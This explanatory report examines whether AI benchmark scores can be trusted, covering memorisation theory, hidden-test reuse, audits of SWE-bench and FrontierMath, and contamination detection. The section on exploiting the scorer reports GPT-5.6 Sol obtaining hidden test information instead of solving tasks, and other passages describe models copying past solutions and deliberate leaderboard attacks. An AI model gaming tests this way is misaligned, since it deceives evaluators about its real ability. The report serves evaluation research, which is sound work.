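Some real data are concentrated enough to be useful. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words. The 10,000 most common make up nearly 93% of all the words written.

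If the distribution is amenable, Evelyn can test the model even though Lauren has seen everything. She splits the sample in two, records the model's answers on one half, and uses the other half to estimate how often each task comes up. Any task in the second half that is missing from the first counts as a failure. This works because the sample already contains nearly everything the model will face, so a model that has memorised those answers will perform well. But it requires more tasks than testing with fresh ones. The number grows roughly as k/α², where k is the number of common cases, instead of 1/α². Talwar shows that in the worst case Evelyn cannot avoid this increase, because Lauren can place her model's errors on tasks that look rarer in the sample than they are.

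Evelyn also doesn't have to assume amenability. She can use the sample to estimate how much probability the most common cases cover, and then give upper and lower bounds on the score that hold for any distribution. If the probability is widely spread, the bounds are too far apart to be useful.

### Two models that give the same answers

The negative half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose Lauren could build either of two models, a solver or a memoriser, and both answer every task in the sample correctly. Outside the sample, the solver is always right and the memoriser is always wrong. Evelyn sees identical outputs, so she has to give both models the same estimate. Their true accuracies differ by the probability that a task drawn from the population falls outside the sample, so her estimate must be wrong by at least half of that for one of them. If the sample covers 1% of the population,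 the solver's accuracy is 100% and the memoriser's is 1%. Evelyn's safest guess is 50.5%, which is off by 49.5 points whichever model she has.

Her error can therefore shrink towards zero only if the uncovered probability does, which is what amenability means. A cleverer scoring rule would not help, because the two sets of outputs are the same. The theorem is weaker than it sounds as a yes-or-no condition, because every population that one could list, even an infinite one, is amenable. A long enough list covers nearly all of it. In practice, the length of that list matters, and for a million equally likely tasks it must include most of them.

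### From a transit chatbot to a claim of AGI

Talwar's example of an easy case is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Passengers often ask the same questions, such as how much a monthly pass costs. The chatbot has to answer that correctly even if the answer is all over the internet, so a tester who left the question out to avoid contamination would be measuring the wrong thing. Contamination does matter when testing the ability to solve novel problems. Repeating a solution one has already seen doesn't show an ability to solve new puzzles, and no list of common puzzles covers the ones nobody has written yet.

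Talwar does not discuss AGI, so this paragraph draws an inference from his theorem. A claim of AGI refers to a population of tasks, which depends on the definition. ARC Prize's definition concerns skills the system does not have yet, which excludes the familiar cases that make a distribution amenable. OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work, which includes routine invoices and standard letters but also a lot of skilled work on situations that have not come up before in quite that form. To the extent that the population lacks a short list of common cases, a tester who sees only answers to possibly familiar tasks cannot tell the solver from the memoriser. A high score on such tasks therefore cannot establish AGI unless something else rules out the memoriser, such as evidence that the tasks were new to the system.

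None of this shows that any actual model is a memoriser. Talwar describes the learner in his proof as very adversarial and leaves open whether a reasonable, checkable restriction on training would let the evaluator do better. No company would deliberately build a system that fails on everything outside a published list. Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes, but the published score does not show where.

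Stale benchmarks can be defended on the grounds that new tasks are rarely new in kind, but for AGI this defence assumes most of what has to be shown. Talwar himself notes that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 types, and that images can form clusters, such as one for each dog breed. If a model that solves one task of a type reliably solves the others, Evelyn only needs to cover the types. That is a sensible assumption for fare enquiries, but a system that carries every solution over to all tasks of the same type already has much of the ability in dispute when the claim is AGI.

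The theorem does not apply to secret tasks, because Lauren no longer has the sample. A secret sample stays fresh even if the developer has trained on thousands of similar tasks, so the score is still a sound estimate of performance on tasks in that format. Training on similar tasks does, however, weaken the inference from success in that format to general ability. Talwar deals only with estimating a score on a fixed population, and explicitly leaves out both changes in the population and whether success on it demonstrates something like reasoning.

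### Checking a model against itself

Talwar also considers the case where Evelyn can give the model new tasks but does not know the correct answers. Such tasks are often much easier to get than tasks with answers. For certain kinds of function, she can use them to detect a memoriser, because a known rule relates the correct answers to different tasks.

Parity functions are the simplest case. A parity function takes a string of zeros and ones, looks at certain secret positions, and returns 0 if the number of ones there is even and 1 if it is odd. For any strings x and r, every parity function c satisfies

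$$c(x) = c(r) + c(x \oplus r) \pmod 2$$

where x ⊕ r is x with each digit flipped wherever r has a one. Say the secret positions are the first and third, so the correct answer for the published string 1011 is 0. Lauren's model has stored that answer, but on unpublished strings it wrongly uses the first and second positions. Evelyn picks r = 0110 at random, which makes x ⊕ r = 1101. The model returns 1 for 0110 and 0 for 1101. These add up to 1, which contradicts the published answer. A model that had learned the right rule would return 1 for both, and 1 + 1 is 0 modulo 2. The wrong rule happens to agree with the right one on about half of all strings, so Evelyn repeats the check on many published strings.

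Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a self-corrector. It recovers what the model's underlying rule implies for a task by querying the model on other, random-looking tasks, so the model cannot use a stored answer. Evelyn compares the corrected answers with the published ones, then uses fresh strings to measure how often the model differs from its own corrected version. With high probability, her estimate of the error rate is at least the true rate and at most a constant multiple of it plus a small margin.

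Talwar proves that this works for parity functions when the digits are independent and none is too predictable. The proof also covers functions that depend on only a few of many inputs, when all inputs are roughly equally likely. Evelyn still needs enough answered examples to determine the rule, about d for a parity function on d digits, and no number of unanswered queries can replace them.

Drafting a contract or working out an unfamiliar game has no known identity like the one for parities, so the method does not carry over to the tasks that matter for AGI. Some other checks are loosely related to it. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question, which Talwar compares to self-correction, can reveal that a model has learned "the answer is C". A model that proves theorems can write its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check without an answer key.

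### How a hidden test set wears out

A hidden test is fully fresh only for models designed without using earlier scores on it. In practice, developers submit a model, see the score, change something and submit again. They never see the tasks, but each score gives them a little information about the hidden answers.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on random data. They generated data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the hidden data, and combined 500 of them. The classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set but would have scored 50% on new data.

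The general result comes from a paper the same team wrote the year before. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) analyzes how large a hidden set must be to answer m questions accurately, where a question might be "how accurate is this model?". Leaving out constants and minor factors, the required size grows as follows.

| How the questions arise and how the tester answers them | Growth of the required test size |
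|---|---|
| All fixed in advance, exact averages | log m |
| Each may depend on earlier answers, exact averages | m |
| Each may depend on earlier answers, random noise added to every answer | √m |
| The same, with a method that coordinates the noise but is too slow for general use | a power of log m |

If 10,000 models are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 2,600 tasks are enough to measure all of them to within five points, only three and a half times as many as for one model. Once developers react to their scores, this efficiency is no longer guaranteed. Adding noise to the scores restores much of it, because noisy scores reveal less about individual tasks.

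*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses test design in passing, reports that ARC Prize's organisers acknowledged a problem of heavy reuse in an earlier ARC benchmark. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a single score only to within about 14 points, and all 10,000 scores together only to within about 25, even if no developer ever changed a system in response to a score.

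A tester can also publish less. *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, proposes a leaderboard that changes only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt attacked both this leaderboard and an ordinary one by submitting random answers and combining the luckier submissions by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the combined entry appeared to improve, while its performance on 8,000 unused labels stayed at chance. Their own leaderboard revealed much less about the hidden labels. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who pay attention only to clear new records already do roughly what the method requires, which might explain why old benchmarks remain more reliable than the theory predicts.

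Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria, because a model can then set a new record in many ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks, using a leaderboard that showed a submission's results only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. On average, the attacker came first on the reused half of the data but not on the unused half in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the leaderboard showed only new records on one overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi do not know how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

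### New photographs, nearly the same ranking

Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this reuse had made the scores unreliable. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling the images as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on the resulting test sets.

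Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the newer, more accurate models lost slightly less than the old ones. If years of tuning to the test had produced the high scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

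Later work supports their explanation. Recht and colleagues had matched the new ImageNet pictures to the old ones by how often paid annotators agreed with the label, but only about ten people had judged each picture. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that a new picture's high agreement rate was often due to chance. When they asked 40 people about each picture, agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias explained all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

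This is useful for deciding which of two image classifiers is better, but less so for language models, since contamination can raise one model's score and not another's. Even a perfectly preserved ranking would not support a claim of AGI, because such a claim is about the level a model has reached. Suppose someone had declared 75% on ImageNet to be the mark of human-like vision. The best model in the study scored 82.9% on the old photographs and would have passed. On the new ones it scored 72.2% and no model did better, so all of them would have failed, even though their ranking was almost unchanged.

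There is also no neutral way to choose between the two sets of photographs. Recht and colleagues assembled two easier versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, and average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three versions. A pass mark based on human performance would also have to change with the test's difficulty, because people agree less about the harder pictures, so the people and the model would need to take the same fresh test. Astra may well deserve to rank above earlier models on ARC-AGI-3, but that would not establish Brockman and Huang's claim that a system had reached a particular level.

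## Reviews and audits of existing benchmarks

Even on fresh tasks, a perfect score means little unless the system actually solved every task. Anyone who relies on the score is trusting the people who wrote the tasks, the answer key and the scoring software. Researchers can check that work by reading the papers that describe it or by going through the tasks one at a time. Going through the tasks is much slower, but it has found more serious faults.

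### What 445 papers report about their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers, all from 2024 or earlier, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The team searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then screened out papers that were not about language models' abilities, introduced no benchmark or needed audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

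About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none, which is the "more than half" that Branford and Kraft cite.

Designers often chose tasks for convenience. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% used some. Only 17.1% drew any tasks at random from a defined population, the procedure that Hoeffding's inequality assumes. Designers took tasks from older benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, and from human examinations or other existing sources in 38.2%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model handles awkward numbers.

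Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about a third compared models with people. A test of OpenAI's charter definition would need both complete real-world tasks and a human comparison. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a 500-task benchmark, sampling error alone gives a score of 80% a margin of about 3.5 points either way, so a reader who sees no margin can easily mistake noise for progress.

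Bean and colleagues offer benchmark designers an eight-part checklist. They ask designers to define precisely what they are measuring, choose a representative sample of tasks, and control for skills the test is not about, such as producing a required output format. Designers should also report the weaknesses of any data set they reuse, prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and justify the step from the tasks to the claim. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, does fairly well on this checklist. Bean and colleagues call it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more explanation from anyone who uses its scores to measure logical reasoning.

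A review of this kind describes a field's habits and cannot establish whether a particular benchmark is sound. The reviewers coded how papers described their tasks, so a benchmark may have excellent tasks that its paper describes carelessly, or a wrong answer key even though its paper satisfies the whole checklist. The coding is also uncertain. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when second reviewers recoded 46 papers, agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ended before ARC-AGI-3 came out.

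### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software, using real problem reports from 12 open-source projects on GitHub. The model gets a report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Hidden tests from the original repair then check whether the change works. Some tests have to switch from failing to passing, and others have to keep passing, to show that nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of the problems for fairness, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

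OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark's problems were responsible for slowing progress. By early 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

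In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A model that wrote a good function under another name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. In one of these, the programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

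The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails, so the flawed share of the whole benchmark is probably lower. If the other 362 problems were all sound, it would be 16.4%. The audit gives no figure for those 362.

OpenAI's selection of problems also limited the kind of flaw its engineers were likely to find. If a problem's tests accept a wrong repair, o3 would probably have "solved" it, so the problem would rarely have entered the audit. Checking only failures mostly reveals good answers that the tests rejected. It matters more how often the tests accept bad answers, because a claim of AGI rests on the passes.

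If no model could fairly solve the 82 flawed problems, even an ideal programmer would score only 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already close to that. A score of 95% would then be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the signs that led OpenAI to look for contamination.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate the benchmark's faults, but it also sells models that compete on it. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, because contamination can inflate the scores of rival models, especially open-source ones. Any programmer can check the examples that OpenAI published, but the total of 82 is much harder to verify.

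Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible and use the audit to criticize inferring general ability from benchmark scores. The contamination findings support this criticism, but the flawed tests mostly count against it, since a test that rejects correct repairs makes a model look worse than it is.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the passes it gave away

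OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), this benchmark has harder and more diverse tasks, and code that models had not yet seen. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited these tasks as well, this time starting from the full public set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. AI agents with access to the code examined each of these repeatedly, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. In a parallel review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers reviewing each one, the number was 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation. The two reviews covered only the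 flagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four groups, which distort scores in different directions.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the prompt does not specify | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Correct work fails |
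| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour | Correct work fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |

The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This fault also matters most to anyone who wants to rely on a high score.

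Some of the best model's passes must have come from broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. Even if the model solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count, were on broken tasks. On those tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, seen the original repair in training, or passed tests that check too little, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

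A simple formula shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose that a share f of the tasks reject every answer, a share g accept every answer, and the faults fall equally on easy and hard tasks. If a system can really solve a proportion t of the tasks, its expected score is

$$S = (1 - f - g)\,t + g$$

If f and g are both 10%, a system with no ability scores 10% and a perfect one scores 90%. A system that solves half the tasks scores exactly 50% because the errors cancel out. The errors distort scores most at the two ends of the scale.

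Of the two kinds of error, only false passes can explain a near-perfect score. If no tasks produce false failures (f = 0) and 10% have tests lenient enough to pass wrong solutions (g = 10%), a perfect score shows only that the system solved the other 90%. The tasks with lenient tests might be the ones it cannot do, perhaps because complicated features are harder to test. Its real failure rate would then be 10%, about twice the upper limit that 55 straight passes would suggest.

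### FrontierMath

Errors in an answer key can go unnoticed for a long time if few people can check it. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and when Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

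The early figure may be low partly because it covered only wrong answers. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. The two wrong answers alone give a rate close to the published 1 in 20. The sample was also so small that two errors are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1% to 19%. If the ten faults were in ten different problems, the range for all faults is about 15% to 46%, which includes the 42% that Epoch later reported.

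In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI search of its benchmark *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. An AI reviewer is cheap enough to run on every problem, which avoids the selection bias of the SWE-bench Verified audit. But it may overlook an error if it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer.

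Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all models' scores rose after the revision, while their ranking stayed similar. This suggests that most of the errors had caused correct solutions to be marked wrong. An incorrect answer key can also give credit to a wrong solution, but only if the solution happens to contain the same mistake. The ranking changed much less than the scores, as it did when Recht and colleagues tested models on new ImageNet photographs.

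Epoch was auditing its own benchmark. OpenAI had funded it and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Both companies therefore had an interest in the benchmark's reputation, and neither gains much from reporting that two-fifths of the problems had errors. However, the corrections raised the scores of all developers' models, including OpenAI's.

For a newer set of 68 problems, Epoch AI requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The auditor then only has to check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, which still takes substantial work. A Google project had already formalised 50 of the statements. Epoch directed an AI system to formalise the other 18 and warns that they may contain errors.

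### Scores won by exploiting the scorer

A system can also pass a task by finding a way around it, even when the task can be solved fairly and a fair solution would be marked correctly. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, on a suite of software tasks. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

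METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

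| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the first as nearly seven working weeks and the second as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. A few disputed runs can move the estimate this far because the suite has so few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

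All three ways of scoring a run in which the model cheated have problems. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out would be reasonable if models cheated equally often on tasks they can and cannot do, but a model may well cheat more when it is stuck. Leaving out these runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

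METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on detecting cheating, because an unnoticed shortcut counts as an ordinary success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

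OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Finding a loophole in a test takes a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure. Someone might still count that ability in the system's favour, but it would count for little under OpenAI's charter definition, because an employer who needs a working program has no use for one that only passes the checker.

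Shortcuts also affected SWE-Bench Pro. Before OpenAI's audit, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Better tests would not have caught this, because a copied solution can be correct.

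Testers have no standard amount to deduct from a score for exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, treats METR's documented cases as examples from particular tasks and harnesses, which give no estimate of how common exploits are. A tester therefore has to look for exploits in the results of the specific system being scored.

### Auditing the passes

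An audit that examines only a system's failures can produce a near-perfect score, because deleting a failed task raises the score even if the system has solved nothing more. Suppose a system passes 85 of 100 tasks, and the auditors find that 10 of the 15 failed tasks are faulty and delete them. The score rises to 85 out of 90, or 94%. If 10 of the 85 passes were also false but nobody checked them, the system really solved only 75 of the 90 tasks, or 83%.

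Before anyone treats a near-perfect score as near-perfect performance, auditors should examine a random sample of the passes. They need the record of the system's steps as well as its final answer, since a copied solution can be identical to an original one. If 299 sampled passes all proved genuine, the same arithmetic as for a perfect score would put the share of false passes below about 1%. On a benchmark with only a few dozen tasks, auditors can check every pass.

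The scorer also needs to be tested. Auditors can give it answers they know to be wrong, incomplete or empty and count how many it accepts. They can also give it correct answers that differ from the reference solution and count how many it rejects. Reading the tasks carefully is not enough. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and at least 82 of the 500 were still flawed.

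Auditors who decide what counts as a faulty task or as cheating only after seeing the results can steer the score, even without meaning to. They should set those rules in advance and publish the score both with and without the disputed tasks, as METR did with its three estimates. Ideally, they would also have no stake in the outcome, but OpenAI and Epoch both had one.

Small scorer errors matter more as a score approaches 100%. A score of 99% suggests that the system fails on 1% of tasks. If an audit can establish only that at most 5% of the passes are false, the real failure rate could be about 6%, six times as high. At a score of 50%, the same uncertainty means the real failure rate could be about 53% instead of 50%.

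## Experiments that detect and measure contamination

An auditor can confirm that a model's answers are correct, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or had seen it before. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that even a word-for-word copy of the published solution doesn't settle this, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. Measuring the effect of contamination requires knowing how the same model would have scored without it, which nobody can observe for a finished commercial model. Some researchers therefore look for traces of test material in models, while others deliberately leak test material into a model and measure the effect.

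### How test material reaches a model

| Route | What arrives | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled web text | Questions and answers from the benchmark's own files | Copies spread to other sites |
| Discussion of solutions | Explanations, translations and reworded versions | Filters look for matching text |
| Data bought or generated for training | Tasks that a supplier or another model based on the benchmark, or the tasks themselves | The developer may not know where a task came from |
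| Logged API queries | Withheld questions that a tester sent to the developer's servers | The tester has to trust the developer not to keep them |
| Web access during the test | Published solutions that the model looks up | Blocking the web removes a tool the system normally has |

Test material can get into the data of careful developers too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One data set contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

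Looking up answers during the test doesn't change the model's weights, so a tester can detect it only by reading the record of what the model did.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own data for test questions. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a document and a benchmark, and for GPT-4 it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Searches like these find copied questions but miss ones that have been reworded.

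Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much contamination filters miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, for texts close in meaning to test questions. A language model then judged which of the closest matches were "semantic duplicates", meaning that learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the seven filters the team tested removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. All seven together removed 0.6% of the duplicates for MBPP. The team ran only five filters on CodeForces, and together they removed 10.9%.

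Some semantic duplicates arise independently of the benchmark. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that programmers would publish whether or not MBPP existed.

Test makers can also add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can then discard any document that contains the code, and a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on one of the files. However, someone who copies a question into a forum post usually leaves out the code. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) mentions DyePack, which plants random markers in the benchmark itself. For example, suppose a tester includes five fake questions and picks each "correct" answer at random from ten options. A model that was not trained on the file would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all five. The method works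 only if test makers add the markers before they publish the benchmark.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

Outsiders usually have access only to the model, and the clearest sign of contamination they can find is that it reproduces benchmark text from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. After one problem from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order with their reference solutions, including a typo from the original. Across all runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

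When the researchers marked every recited task as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. This correction is too harsh to estimate ability, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the recited tasks without having memorized them. A model with no recited tasks may still have seen the test, because the researchers counted only complete, verbatim matches.

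*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looks at agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. While solving tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state rules found only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, whereas the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. When asked for its instructions in a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests check. Those ranges are fairly conventional, so a good musician might have guessed them. Guessing is a less likely explanation for an earlier result from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that Kimi K3.1 still followed the rule.

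Another test uses the order of the questions. Oren and colleagues' 2024 method, which Opoku and Banahene describe, compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. If the published order is arbitrary and the model was not trained on the file, the original should rank first against 99 shuffles only about 1% of the time. The method produces few false alarms, but it needs probabilities that many companies don't release, and it can miss a benchmark that the developer shuffled before training.

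Small leaks are especially hard to find. Oren's team released models after deliberately including one copy of one benchmark and two copies of another in their training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that every detector another group tried on these models scored within a few points of chance at telling leaked questions from unleaked ones.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three statistical contamination detectors on 25 models. The detectors were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%). The first compares the suspect questions with questions the model has definitely not seen, and raises false alarms when the two sets differ in other ways. The second generates its own comparison questions, but a benchmark is too small for it to do this well. The third, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other questions from the same data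 set makes it less confident, which suggests that the model was trained on that data set. In one experiment, CoDeC reported contamination for every set, including those the model had never seen, and so was right exactly half the time. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that also found no consistently reliable method.

A negative result may also mean only that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of questions an audit needs:

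$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2$$

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen. The detector's strength, e, is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The constant is set for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If e is 0.5 and the model has seen a tenth of the benchmark, the audit needs about 2,500 questions. With 120 questions, the audit would reliably detect a leak only if the model had seen at least 45% of them. Shihab and colleagues found the formula inaccurate for small audits, so these figures are only a guide.

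### Newly written tests

A tester can avoid these problems by writing new questions that match the old ones and comparing the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in the best-known example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, which had become a standard benchmark for school mathematics.

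The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult, so the team checked this. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder and perhaps slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

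Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But contamination did not account for most of their ability, since Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

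Those models are now several generations old, and more recent comparisons have found larger drops on harder work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares 89 programming tasks with versions that have altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also be harder, and without results from people who tried both versions, or from a model known not to have seen the original tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to familiarity.

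Testers can also use questions from after a model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data, as OpenAI did with recent software vulnerabilities. This rules out direct copying if the cutoff date is accurate and the model has no web access. But a recent question may repeat an old one, and the difficulty of the questions can change over time.

### Leaking test data on purpose

To find out how much contamination raises a score, researchers can add a known amount of test data to the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the number of correct solutions, but at about 100 copies scores rose sharply. The gains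 disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect of the contamination.

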